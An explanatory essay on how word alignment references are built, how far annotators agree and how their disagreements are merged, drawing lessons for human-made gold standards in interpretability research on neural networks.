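# Word alignment evaluation and what it teaches about gold standards for interpretability

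## What word alignment and interpretability evaluations measure

Word alignment is the task of marking which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. It grew out of machine translation research in the early 1990s. Since the late 1990s, researchers have checked alignment programs against a gold standard, or reference, which is a set of links that bilingual people drew by hand. Interpretability is a younger and less clearly defined field that aims to explain how a neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, produces its output. Its researchers also need to tell good answers from bad ones, and some of them have borrowed the same approach of writing down the right answers first and scoring methods against them.

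Few publications compare word alignment with interpretability, so most of what alignment can teach about interpretability is inference. All of these inferences are limited because a person who knows English and French can look at two sentences and judge whether a link between two words is right, but nobody can look at the input to a neural network and see the mechanism that turns it into an output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people who understood a model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation.

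### Linking words, phrases and nothing at all

Mihalcea and Pedersen organised a public contest for alignment programs. Their paper, *An Evaluation Exercise for Word Alignment* (2003), explains the task with the English sentence "They had gone." and its French translation "Ils étaient allés." "They" corresponds to "Ils", "had" to "étaient" and "gone" to "allés". The full stops make a fourth link, because the contest counted punctuation marks as words. *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models* (Och and Ney, 2003) defines an alignment generally as any set of pairs of word positions, one position from each sentence. Two four-word sentences allow 16 possible links, and since each can be present or absent, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible alignments.

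In real translations, words often do not match one to one. In one English Bible Noah begins "to be a husbandman", and in a French one he begins to "cultiver la terre", to till the soil. The phrases mean the same thing in context, but their individual words do not pair up. Melamed's *Annotation Style Guide for the Blinker Project* told annotators who linked English and French Bible verses by hand to link such phrases as wholes, joining every word on one side to every word on the other. Four English words and three French words make 12 links. The rule is sensible, but it is a convention. It links "be" to "terre" although they do not mean the same thing, and a different guide could have asked for one link here, or none. The convention also has a drawback when links are counted, because this one phrase has three times as many as the whole of "They had gone."

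Annotators use a null link for words that have no counterpart in the other language. Melamed's example is a verse that opens with "And he said" in English, while the French begins with the speech itself. Under the guide's test, annotators may mark the extra words as untranslated if deleting them would bring the two verses closer in meaning. Otherwise, some word on the other side shares part of their meaning and should be linked to them. *Manual Annotation of Translational Equivalence* describes the software that *Blinker* annotators used, which showed them the next verses only after they had accounted for every word, so they couldn't skip a hard word by leaving it blank.

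### Why translation systems needed the links

In 1993 Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, set out five models of translation that became known as the IBM models, after their employer. The models learned from the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which exist in both English and French. Earlier methods had already paired up the sentences, but nobody had marked the words. Brown and colleagues therefore treated the alignment as a hidden variable, something the model assumes is there but never observes. The probability of a French sentence *f* given an English sentence *e* is a sum over every alignment *a* that could connect them:

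$$\Pr(f \mid e) = \sum_a \Pr(f, a \mid e)$$

Training starts from a guess at how likely each English word is to produce each French word. The procedure uses that guess to work out which alignments are probable, counts how often each pair of words is linked in them, and uses the counts as its next guess. After enough rounds, the model has learned links that were not labeled in its training data, and it gives the most probable alignment of any sentence pair as a by-product. To keep the computation manageable, the models allowed each French word only one connection, either to an English word or to an imaginary empty word that serves as a null link. Brown and colleagues knew that this was too strict. One of their examples pairs "The poor don't have any money" with "Les pauvres sont démunis", where the four words "don't have any money" together produce "sont démunis".

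Phrase-based translation was a response to cases like that. It translates short runs of words and needs a large table of phrase pairs. Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003), in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, filled the table from word alignments, accepting a phrase pair only if the words inside it link to each other and to nothing outside. A single link can therefore affect many phrase pairs. The four correct links in "They had gone." allow ten phrase pairs, from "had" / "étaient" up to the whole sentence. Adding one wrong link, from "They" to "allés", leaves only four of the ten.

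*Word-Based Alignment, Phrase-Based Translation*, by Lopez and Resnik, explains that a missing phrase pair may leave the system unable to translate that phrase correctly, and that a bad pair adds noise to the phrase table. Researchers had therefore often assumed that better alignments would give better translations. But alignments also had other uses, such as building bilingual dictionaries, and many studies scored them by comparing them with a reference, which is intrinsic evaluation. Outcome evaluation measures how well the output serves a later task, in this case translation.

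### Counting right and wrong links

Och and Ney did not want to punish a program for a choice on which reasonable people might differ, so they asked annotators for two kinds of link. A Sure link is unambiguous, and a system must find it. A Possible link is one that a system may include without penalty, and annotators used it mostly for idioms, free translations and small grammatical words with no clear partner. Every Sure link also counts as Possible. (Mihalcea and Pedersen write "Probable" for the same thing.) If *A* is the set of links a system proposes, *S* the Sure links and *P* the Possible ones, then

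$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap P|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Precision is the share of proposed links that are right, meaning that they appear in the generous set. Recall is the share of required links, those in the strict set, that the system found.

Suppose that, in the sentence about the poor, the annotators mark "The" / "Les" and "poor" / "pauvres" as Sure, and mark the eight links between "don't have any money" and "sont démunis" as Possible. The reference has two Sure links and ten Possible ones, because Sure links also count as Possible. A program proposes four links: "The" / "Les", "have" / "sont", "money" / "démunis" and, wrongly, "any" / "pauvres". Three of the four are in the Possible set, so precision is 0.75. The program found one of the two Sure links, so recall is 0.5.

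The F-measure combines the two figures as a weighted harmonic mean:

$$F_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha/\text{precision} + (1-\alpha)/\text{recall}}$$

The program scores 0.60 with α at 0.5, the balanced version that Mihalcea and Pedersen used. A lower α favours recall, and because this program's recall is lower than its precision, its score drops to 0.54 at α = 0.2. The field's usual score, the alignment error rate, combines the same counts into one number, and a lower rate is better.

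Evaluators who agree on the formulas must still decide what goes into the sets. Mihalcea and Pedersen scored every entry in their contest twice, once with null links added for every unlinked word and once with all null links removed. Och and Ney trained their models without any hand-made links. Training adjusted the models to make the translated text as probable as possible, which they point out need not have much to do with alignment quality. They used the reference only afterwards, to check whether the links that helped the model were also links a person would draw.

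### Three kinds of claim about a neural network

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of components to produce an output. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but interpreting them is hard. Claims about them take several forms.

An attribution method scores how much each input word or internal component contributed to an output. If a network labels a film review as negative, the method might put most of the weight on the word "tedious" and very little on "the". The scores are usually shown as a heat-map over the text. Some methods compute them from gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if a piece of the input changed slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that such scores identify which inputs matter but not what the network does with them.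 It also reports that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

A circuit is a claim that a particular subset of the network's components and connections carries out a particular behaviour. The survey's worked example is the induction circuit. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model tends to continue with C. In a small two-layer model, two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, produce this behaviour together. The earlier head copies information about each item to the position after it, so C's position now contains information about the B before it. When the model reaches the second B, the later head uses that information to locate C and makes C the likely next item. This claim is much more detailed than a heat-map, and it can be wrong in more ways.

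Feature descriptions are short texts that say what makes some internal unit active. The simplest case is a single neuron that responds to the word "blue" and to little else. Most neurons are less obliging and respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE rewrites an activation *h* as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. Its standard training objective penalises two quantities,

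$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where *z* lists how active each feature is and *D* rebuilds the original activation from that list. The first term punishes bad reconstruction, and the second, with a weight λ, pushes most entries of *z* to zero. Nothing in the objective gives a feature a name. For that, automated pipelines gather the passages on which the feature is most active and infer what they have in common, often with a language model writing the description. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add an awkward fact: SAE features are not a unique way of dividing up a network's activity, and individual features can change from one training run to the next.

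### Checking the claims

The standard check is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a model's input or internal activity to see how the output changes. If deleting "tedious" from the review leaves the label negative with the same confidence, the heat-map looks doubtful. Inside the network, researchers can remove a component or replace its activations with those from another run. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses "ablation" for removal alone and "activation patching" for substitution. A circuit is necessary if knocking it out harms the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when researchers overwrite everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted input. Few small circuits pass both tests cleanly, and by the survey's estimate a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

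Ablation gives evidence about the model itself, which human annotators cannot provide, but that evidence is narrow. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, since an experiment can show that a component affects the output while leaving several explanations of what the component does. A small effect also does not prove that a component was unimportant, because when researchers ablate attention heads, later components can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. The result can also depend on what replaces the ablated component's output.

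All these checks are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg show how much the two could differ with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these heat-maps than without them, because highlighted punctuation is a sign of a wrong answer. Yet every heat-map misrepresents how the system decided. The stakes are higher when, for example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

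Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings nor human-made gold labels, because both pull the result towards what people think the model ought to have done. If they are right, comparing explanations with a human-written reference, as word alignment evaluation does with alignments, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. They would rather measure faithfulness by degrees, because every explanation simplifies and so will always have a counter-example.

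### Difficulties that the two fields share

The difference in what people can judge does not make the alignment record irrelevant, because three troubles turn up on both sides.

The right answer may be ambiguous. Och and Ney call correspondence between words "subjective", and Brown and colleagues at IBM treated every alignment as correct with some probability. But they had decided what a link was before training began, whereas no designer specified what the features or circuits of a language model should be, so the ambiguity is greater in a neural network. According to the survey, many behaviours also use redundant pathways, so a circuit that accounts for most of a behaviour can still leave out parts that matter.

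Annotators also disagree, even when they are fluent and have instructions. Melamed's rules are detailed because nine annotators worked from a first draft of them and produced different links. The differences fell into about a dozen types, and the preferred style for each was put to a vote. Anyone who asks people to mark the important words in a text, or to describe what a set of passages has in common, should expect similar disagreement.

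Finally, scores can reward the wrong thing. Fraser observed that programs tuned to the alignment error rate tend to propose very few links and still get unreasonably good scores. In *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, Fraser and Marcu (2007) found no study from the preceding five years showing that large gains on that score led to better translation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar bias in interpretability. Researchers often show that people can understand an explanation but give less attention to whether it matches the mechanism, which favours persuasive explanations.

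## How far bilingual annotators agree on which words correspond

Blinker was one of the first projects to build a word alignment reference and measure its reliability. According to *Manual Annotation of Translational Equivalence*, the University of Pennsylvania paid seven people in 1998 to link the words in 250 pairs of English and French Bible verses, about 7,500 English words and 8,200 French ones. Five people annotated each pair. Of the seven, one was a linguist or professional translator and another was a native French speaker, but three rated their French as only good enough for the university's language requirement.

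Melamed had tried the task alone and was amazed at how many words went unlinked by accident, so the software did not let annotators skip any. Melamed concedes that people are unreliable when forced to make hard decisions. Annotators could instead have corrected the output of an alignment program, a method that had given more reliable results when other researchers labelled parts of speech. Melamed rejected it because it would have biased the reference towards the program whose output was corrected.

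Four of the annotators cast the votes that shaped the style guide, and the whole group settled later cases by email. (Melamed's guide puts nine people in the trial round before the votes, the project paper seven.)

### Measuring agreement

Let *X* and *Y* be the sets of links that two people draw for the same sentences. Blinker and several later projects measured agreement as

$$D(X,Y) = \frac{2|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

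or twice the number of shared links divided by the total number that the two people drew. This is the balanced F-measure with one annotator standing in for the program and the other for the reference, and it comes out the same whichever way round they go.

*A Gold Standard for English–Swedish Word Alignment* (Holmqvist and Ahrenberg, 2011) compares several sets of guidelines on "He gave me the book" and its translation "Han gav boken till mig". The ending of "boken" means "the", and "till" means "to". An annotator who follows the Blinker rules links both "the" and "book" to "boken", and both "till" and "mig" to "me", making six links in total. Another set of rules gives "the" and "till" null links because neither has a word of its own in the other language. That leaves four ordinary links, all shared with the first annotator, so agreement is 2 × 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.8. If null links count too,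 the second annotator also has six links, still with four shared, and agreement drops to 0.67. Both annotators understand the sentence and have applied their rules correctly.

The formula leaves out pairs of words that neither person linked. *Building a golden collection of parallel Multi-Language Word Alignments*, by Graça, Pardal and colleagues, explains that most pairs in any sentence are unlinked, so counting them would make agreement look far too high. With those pairs included, our two annotators of the Swedish sentence agreed on 23 of the 25 possible links, or 92%, and the figure would be even higher for a longer sentence.

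Nor does the formula correct for chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of matching decisions and *p*ₑ the rate to expect if each annotator had placed the same number of links at random. For plain links it makes little difference. Two people who each scattered 20 links at random over a pair of 20-word sentences would share about one of them, so chance alone gives agreement of only about 5%. Kruijff-Korbayová, Chvátalová and Postolache (2006), in *Annotation Guidelines for Czech-English Word Alignment*, calculated both measures on the same annotations and got 93.9% from the formula and a kappa of 0.936. They also point out a weakness in kappa. Links tend to run along the diagonal of the grid of word pairs, since the two languages often keep a similar order, and nobody hesitates over the empty corners. Kappa treats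 those corners as being as hard as everything else, so it misses the agreement that people would reach by following word order alone.

The choice of measure matters more when annotators also label their links. Macken (2010), in *An annotation scheme and Gold Standard for Dutch-English word alignment*, had colleagues annotate eight texts and calculated both a kappa over six link categories and a weighted agreement rate that ignored the categories. Two of the texts had the same kappa, 0.73, but weighted rates of 0.84 and 0.94. Agreement figures from different projects are therefore only roughly comparable.

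Agreement also falls when annotators think that two phrases correspond but differ over how finely to divide them. Ozdowska (2007), in *Trois expériences d’évaluation dans le cadre du développement d’un système d’alignement sous-phrastique*, gives the example of "is considered to be" and "est considérée comme", with "is considered" treated as a single word. An annotator who links the two phrases as wholes draws nine links. One who pairs "is considered" with "est considérée" and "to be" with "comme" draws four, and the agreement between the two annotators is 0.62.

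Blinker reduced this effect by weighting the links. Each French word had a weight of 1, split equally among its links, and Melamed calculated agreement from those weights instead of counting links. Melamed then repeated the calculation with the English words splitting the weight, and averaged the two rates. The nine links in Ozdowska's example would together weigh as much as three one-to-one links.

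### What the Blinker annotators achieved, and what they were paid for

With that weighting, average agreement between pairs of annotators was 83.1% on the first 100 verse pairs and 80.6% on the other 150, which Melamed sums up as roughly 82%. Agreement between individual pairs of annotators ranged from 74% to 90%. The two who agreed most closely were the French professional and one of the three people with the weakest French, so fluency doesn't seem to explain the range.

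Function words such as articles, prepositions and auxiliary verbs caused most of the difficulty. Translators change these first when they paraphrase, and most of the style guide dealt with them. When Melamed removed every link involving a function word, agreement rose to 92.1% and 90.8% on the two parts. However, only 38% of the English words remained, so the higher rates describe a minority of the text.

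All of these rates come from annotators who had a financial reason to agree. Melamed emailed them that the project was "more interested in consistency than correctness", since correctness was often subjective in this task. He also announced a bonus. For each set of verses, the project would compare everyone's links on the difficult pairs. The annotator who matched the others best would get the largest share of a $320 pool, the next two would get smaller shares, and the last two would get nothing. An annotator could earn up to $200 this way, about twenty hours' wages.

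Because of the bonus, an annotator who thought a link was right but expected the others to leave it out would earn more by leaving it out too. The 82% rate therefore measures how well people can reproduce a set of conventions when they try hard to, and it probably overstates how often they would have reached the same judgement unprompted. We can't tell by how much, because everyone in the project was offered the bonus. The rate is also not evidence that the links are correct, since five people who all obey the rule about linking whole phrases will all link "be" to "terre".

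There is still a good case for paying annotators to agree, as Melamed did. The right answer in word alignment is partly a matter of convention, and a program's developers need a stable target. The bonus also makes the remaining disagreement more informative, because people with a style guide and money at stake still differed on nearly a fifth of their weighted links. And any bilingual reader can still spot an absurd link. A project that paid people to agree on what a feature inside a neural network represents would lack that safeguard.

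### Conventions that nobody had written down

Annotators can disagree because the rules don't cover a case, because someone made a careless mistake, or because the sentences have no single correct alignment. More rules help only with the first, so it matters how much of the disagreement comes from each cause.

Missing rules caused much of the disagreement in *Czech-English Word Alignment* (Bojar and Prokopová, 2006). Two annotators independently linked the words of 515 *Wall Street Journal* sentences to their Czech translations, using simple guidelines that the team had agreed on after looking at a few examples. They labelled each link as Sure, Possible or part of a phrase. The mismatch rate was 18.2%, or 81.8% agreement under the formula above. About half of the mismatches concerned only the label, and ignoring link types reduced the rate to 9.0%.

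The annotators disagreed most about pronouns, including 94% of the links for "he" and 88% of those for "We". Czech usually drops the subject pronoun and shows the person in the verb ending, and the guidelines did not say whether to link an English "he" to the Czech verb or leave it unlinked. Such high rates suggest that each annotator consistently followed a different policy. Commas show the same pattern at a lower rate. Where only the Czech sentence had a comma, one annotator linked it to a conjunction and the other left it unlinked.

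Czech has no articles, so the rule was to link each English article to the main noun of the matching Czech phrase. Annotators still disagreed on 40% of the links for "the" and about 27% of those for "a". Sometimes it was unclear which word was the main one, and sometimes the Czech had no matching noun. For instance, "We learned a lesson" becomes a Czech verb meaning roughly "we taught ourselves", so there is no noun to link "a" to.

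Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues worked on the same collection of texts with much fuller instructions. They extended Melamed's guide to about 20 further types of case, with 99 examples, and settled the pronoun question by linking the English subject to the Czech verb. A second annotator, new to the project, read the instructions, practised on 20 sentences, discussed the results once and then annotated 50 sentences alone. Agreement with the first annotator was 93.9%. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues compared this with the 18% mismatch in the other Czech-English project, but their figure ignores the type of link. If type is ignored in both projects, the mismatch is 6% in theirs and 9% in the other. The detailed rules seem to have removed about a third of the disagreement, though the people and the sentences were also different.

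In the four-language project, Graça and colleagues measured agreement among the same annotators before and after revising the guidelines. They took sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, English, French and Spanish and had four people annotate all six language pairs, with two people on each pair. On the first 20 sentences they used for testing, agreement averaged 84.0%. They found that most disagreements came from conflicting readings of the guidelines. For example, some annotators always linked compound nouns as a block, while others did so only when the meaning could not be divided between the parts. After the revision, agreement on the next 20 sentences averaged 91.6%, even though these were longer and harder.

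Serious disagreements, where one annotator drew a Sure link and the other drew nothing, fell the most, from 7.4% to 2.6%. Practice may explain some of this drop, because two of the four annotators had no annotation experience before the first test.

### Slips

A slip is a link that an annotator would take back on a second look. The best evidence on slips comes from Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues. Their main annotator, who had written much of the guidelines, aligned the same 50 sentences twice, several months apart. The two versions agreed at 95.0%, and a newcomer's version agreed with the first at 94%. Once the rules were detailed, then, a second person added very little disagreement to what one person produced alone.

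Some of that 5% must have causes other than carelessness. An annotator who finds two links equally good may choose different ones at different times, and the guidelines kept growing during the project. The figure is better read as an upper limit on careless errors, and it comes from only 50 sentences.

Bad tools also cause mistakes. When one verse in a Blinker pair was much longer than the other, the lines on the screen ran nearly vertical and blurred together. One annotator admitted sometimes giving up on linking a word at the top to one at the bottom, and warned Melamed to expect some extra "not-linked" marks. Those marks can't be told apart from considered judgements that a word has no counterpart.

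### Sentences with no single right answer

Annotators would sometimes disagree even if the rules were perfect and they followed them with perfect attention. In one Blinker verse, the English has officials bringing barley and straw "to the proper place", while the French has them bring it to the place where the king was, each according to the orders he had received. Melamed suspects that both versions derive from a third text rather than one from the other, in which case no rule could determine which French words correspond to "proper".

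The Possible label exists for doubtful links, but annotators can also disagree about which links are doubtful. Holmqvist and Ahrenberg, two experts who had written their guidelines together, both annotated 192 English-Swedish sentence pairs and calculated their agreement separately for each type of link. They agreed on 93.7% of Sure links, 79.6% of null links and 55.2% of Possible links. Their totals imply that at least one of them marked about 1,100 links as Possible, and that both marked only about 420 of these.

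Part of the gap may come from the annotators' tools. They drew most of the Sure links in a program that suggested links to accept or reject, then added the Possible links in a plain editor. If both annotators accepted the same suggestions, their agreement on Sure links would rise for a reason that has little to do with the language. Melamed had wanted to avoid this bias.

The label also covers more than one kind of case. Holmqvist and Ahrenberg used it when two words matched in grammar but not in meaning, as with "worst" and the Swedish for "larger", and also when they were unsure. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues had the same problem with the grey squares in their annotation software, which stood for both a weak correspondence and an annotator's uncertainty, so they proposed separate labels. An annotator can be quite certain that a correspondence is weak, and a reference that uses one label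 for weakness and uncertainty loses that information.

*Does mBERT understand Romansh?* (2023), a study of German and Romansh, takes the opposite approach to Blinker's forced choice. Its annotators linked only unambiguous words in 600 sentence pairs, and every link counted as Sure. This should make the reference more consistent, but it also means we can learn little from a program's score about how the program handles difficult words.

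The amount of ambiguity depends heavily on the text. Ozdowska and two other bilingual annotators linked samples from three English-French collections under the same rules. Average agreement was 0.89 on agricultural research, 0.86 on questions to the European Commission and 0.77 on Canadian parliamentary debates. The debates were translated much more freely, with one-to-one links making up 39 to 45% of the correspondences, compared with 57 to 64% in the research articles. Some of the drop comes from the way agreement was counted, because Ozdowska did not weight the links, so long phrases, which produce many links, had more influence on the score. Still, high agreement on one kind of text is weak evidence about another. For *XL-WA*, Martelli, Bejgu and colleagues (2023) built references for 14 language pairs but, for lack of time, checked agreement in only two, on a sample of about 50 sentence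 pairs. Kappa was 0.94 for Danish and 0.89 for Italian. They infer that annotation was consistent across all 14 pairs, but they did not measure agreement for the other 12, which include Korean and Arabic.

### Errors on words that people dispute

Human disagreement also affects how to interpret a program's errors. Bojar and Prokopová ran GIZA++, the standard alignment program of the time, on their Czech-English sentences and checked whether its errors fell on the words their annotators had disagreed about. Those words made up 15.5% of the Czech words but accounted for 38% of the program's errors on the Czech side. The equivalent share of errors for English works out to 36%.

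That was after they had improved the program's input by reducing Czech words to their dictionary forms and replacing rare words with their parts of speech. Before the improvement, disputed words made up about 30% of the errors. The share rose because all the progress came on words that the annotators agreed about. Errors on those words fell from 35.7% of all Czech words to 25.0%, while the program almost never got disputed words right, before or after. Bojar and Prokopová conclude that human disagreement will limit measured accuracy unless researchers redefine the task slightly.

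The ceiling is probably real, but the scoring may make it look lower than it is. The reference for a disputed word combined both annotators' links, so a program that matched one annotator exactly could still be marked wrong.

In *MockConf* (Javorský, Bojar and Yvon, 2025), professional translators linked transcripts of speeches to the words of student interpreters, who shorten and rephrase as they go. Two of the translators annotated the same Czech-English recording. Scored against each other, they reached an F-measure of only 0.66 or 0.71, depending on which of them served as the reference. An automatic aligner matched them about as well as they matched each other, scoring 0.65 against one and 0.71 against the other. On this recording, scores against the reference do not separate the program from a second translator. They still reveal a poor aligner, since a simpler method scored below 0.3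 against both.

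## How annotators' disagreements were merged into one reference

Under the Blinker rules, "He gave me the book" and "Han gav boken till mig" have six links between them. They have only four under the rules of LinES, a collection of English-Swedish texts for studying how translators depart from the original. Holmqvist and Ahrenberg also align the two sentences under the EPPS rules, which Lambert and colleagues wrote in 2005 for English and Spanish. This third alignment keeps all six links, marking the four shared ones as Sure and the two extra ones, "the" / "boken" and "me" / "till", as Possible.

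Suppose one program proposes all six links and another proposes only the four. Against the Blinker reference, the six-link program is perfect and the four-link program has a recall of 0.67. Against the LinES reference, the four-link program is perfect and the six-link program has a precision of 0.67. Both are perfect against the EPPS reference. Holmqvist and Ahrenberg see this as fair to programs that follow either convention, and they based their own rules on EPPS. But you can't tell from a score against such a reference which convention a program follows.

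The choice of rules can also depend on what the links are for. Holmqvist and Ahrenberg used Sure, Possible and null links for the 192 sentence pairs meant for testing programs. A single annotator linked another 972 pairs, meant for training programs, without the Sure and Possible labels and under rules close to Blinker's.

### Four ways to merge two annotations

Annotators who share guidelines still disagree on some links, but most projects need a single reference. Suppose annotator 1 marks links *a*, *b* and *c* as Sure and *d* as Possible, while annotator 2 marks *a* and *b* as Sure and *c* and *e* as Possible. They agree on *a* and *b*, differ over how certain *c* is, and each marks one link that the other leaves out.

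Och and Ney keep a link as Sure only if both annotators called it Sure, and they pool everything that either annotator drew:

$$S = S_1 \cap S_2, \qquad P = P_1 \cup P_2$$

In the example, *a* and *b* are Sure, and *c*, *d* and *e* are only Possible.

Under Holmqvist and Ahrenberg's rule, a link becomes Possible if the annotators disagree about whether to draw it or how to label it. For ordinary links, this always gives the same result as Och and Ney's formula. The difference is in null links, which Och and Ney's annotators did not draw. If one of the Swedish project's annotators gave a word a null link and the other linked it to something, the null link was dropped and the other annotator's link became Possible.

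Bojar and Prokopová call a link Sure if one annotator called it Sure and the other drew it with any label. This rule promotes *c* to Sure and leaves *d* and *e* Possible. They wanted more Sure links because a program isn't penalized for omitting a Possible one, so a reference with too many Possible links is a weak test.

The Romanian-English team in the 2003 contest had its annotators draw links without labels. A third annotator judged the links the first two disagreed on, and every link in the final version counted as Sure. In our example, both annotators drew *a*, *b* and *c*, so the third would decide only about *d* and *e*.

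The table scores a program that proposes *a*, *b* and *d* against each possible result.

| Merging rule | Sure links | Possible only | Precision | Recall | Balanced F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure only if both annotators said Sure | a, b | c, d, e | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sure if one said Sure and the other drew the link | a, b, c | d, e | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Third annotator accepts d only | a, b, c, d | none | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
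| Third annotator accepts d and e | a, b, c, d, e | none | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Third annotator rejects both | a, b, c | none | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Third annotator accepts e only | a, b, c, e | none | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The same three links score from 0.57 to 1.00. The effect on a whole reference is smaller, because annotators agree on most links, but still noticeable. In the English-Swedish reference, 73% of the non-null links are Sure. I estimate from the published percentages that Bojar and Prokopová's rule would have raised that to about 79%.

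Before merging the two alignments, Och and Ney also tried to reduce disagreement by showing each annotator where the alignments differed and asking both to improve their work where possible. This should catch many mistakes, though an annotator may also give way where both readings were defensible.

Och and Ney point out that, after merging, each annotator's Sure links have an error rate of 0% against the reference. The formula guarantees this because an annotator's Sure links always include the ones that both annotators called Sure, and all of them are in the pooled set. Holmqvist and Ahrenberg also got zero for both of their annotations, which they attribute to both being valid human alignments. But a careless annotator would have scored zero too, because careless work shrinks the reference's Sure set and enlarges its Possible set. When scored against each other, their two annotations had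 error rates of 3.26% and 5.78%.

### What the merged reference leaves out

If two annotators can each mark a link as Sure, mark it as Possible or leave it out, there are eight combinations in which at least one of them marks it. Och and Ney's rule turns one of these into a Sure link and the other seven into Possible links, while Bojar and Prokopová's turns three into Sure links and five into Possible ones. Except for Sure links under Och and Ney's rule, readers can't tell from the merged label which combination produced it.

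The published figures imply that the English-Swedish reference has about 1,235 Possible links, and that about two thirds of them are there because the annotators disagreed. Both annotators had chosen Possible for only about 420. For roughly 290 more, one had chosen Sure and the other Possible. For the rest, more than 500, only one of the two had drawn a link. A user of the finished reference can't tell which Possible links came from disagreement.

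Merging also hides why the annotators disagreed. In the Czech-English project, the annotators probably followed different policies on whether to link "he" to a Czech verb. After merging, a link that one of them drew as a matter of policy looks the same as a link drawn by accident, or one in a sentence with no single right answer. Bojar and Prokopová studied the disagreements before merging because they thought the words on which annotators differed needed closer linguistic analysis.

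Pooling can also make an answer count as correct when no annotator gave it. English financial news may repeat the dollar sign several times in a sentence where the Czech has "dolarů" only once. Bojar and Prokopová's annotators had to decide which sign to link to that word, or whether to link them all. If one annotator chose the first sign and the other chose the second, a program that linked both would be counted as correct under the pooled reference.

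Asking a third person to decide avoids that problem and can remove careless errors, which pooling keeps as acceptable answers. But the resulting reference doesn't record where the annotators disagreed, so scoring penalizes a program as much for matching the overruled annotator as for proposing an absurd link.

Macken notes that the field has no generally accepted way to build a reference. Macken's labels preserve more of the reasons a phrase was difficult to align. Fuzzy links join paraphrased or loosely translated sections as wholes, and regular links inside them join the words that correspond. In one Dutch-English example, "Totalitarianism" has a fuzzy link to "van het totalitarisme" and a regular link to "totalitarisme" alone. A user can see what kind of difficulty the phrase posed, but not whether annotators disagreed about it.

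The simplest safeguard is to publish each person's annotations separately. Other researchers can then apply any merging rule, whereas they cannot recover the original annotations from a merged version. The same applies to interpretability references that combine several people's judgements of which words justify a decision.

### Two schemes in one contest

The 2003 contest shows how merging rules can complicate a comparison between languages. For English and French, Mihalcea and Pedersen used 447 sentence pairs from Och and Ney, whose reference intersected the annotators' Sure links and pooled the others. For Romanian and English, they used 248 pairs on which a third annotator had settled the disagreements. The Romanian-English annotators also marked null links themselves, whereas the organisers added them to the English-French data by giving one to every word without a link.

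Mihalcea and Pedersen calculated 14 scores for each entry. They measured precision, recall and F-measure on the Sure links and again on the Probable links (their name for Possible), plus the alignment error rate. They calculated each of these with and without null links. Seven teams submitted 27 entries, for a total of 378 scores.

Without null links, the best error rate was 5.71% for English-French and 28.86% for Romanian-English. Mihalcea and Pedersen attribute the gap to training data, since the programs had about 20 million words for English-French and only 1 million for Romanian-English. That probably explains much of it, but the references differed too. Programs had to find only the links that two annotators had both called Sure for English-French, but every link in the reference, including the difficult ones, for Romanian-English.

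One program, ProAlign from the University of Alberta, competed in both language pairs. Its error rate was nearly 24 points lower on English-French than on Romanian-English, but its F-measure on Sure links was only about 10 points higher. On Probable links, the best F-measure was lower for English-French (51.2%) than for Romanian-English (71.1%).

The organisers acknowledge that the Probable scores are "not directly comparable", because one set pooled two people's links and the other required agreement. They trust the Sure scores more because both Sure sets required agreement. But disputed links dropped out of the English-French Sure set, while the third annotator could keep them in the Romanian-English one. The contest therefore can't show how much of the gap in scores comes from the languages, the training data or the references.

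Counting null links changed the English-French ranking. ProAlign had the lowest of the 14 error rates when the organisers ignored null links. When they included them, its rate rose from 5.71% to 33.71% and it fell to ninth place. Ralign scored 18.50% both times and moved from fifth place to first. ProAlign's rate probably rose because it left many words unlinked, and the organisers by default gave each of these a null link that the reference often lacked.

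### References in use today

Researchers still use both 2003 references. *OmniAlign* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a new alignment model on nine language pairs and lists all the error rates in one table. The model's error rate is 2.7% on French-English and 16.7% on Romanian-English. The table allows fair comparisons between programs on the same language pair, but comparisons across language pairs mix differences between languages with differences between references.

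References now influence the programs as well as the scores. Yang and colleagues trained their model on 300 of the French-English sentence pairs and 150 of the Romanian-English ones, then tested it on the rest. BinaryAlign, a competing program, trains a separate version for each language pair and reached a 7.4% error rate on Romanian-English. This may be partly because each version can learn the conventions of a single reference, while a shared model has to fit several. BinaryAlign did worse than the shared model on five of six language pairs outside the training data. That fits the explanation, although specialising in a language could have the same effect.

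Many newer references have only one type of link and little or nothing to merge. For *Does mBERT understand Romansh?*, one person drew all the links with software that had no Possible label, hence the rule of linking only unambiguous words. The study names both the single annotator and the missing label as shortcomings. (Whether a reference should contain only Sure links is a separate dispute, which turns on how well the scores predict translation quality.)

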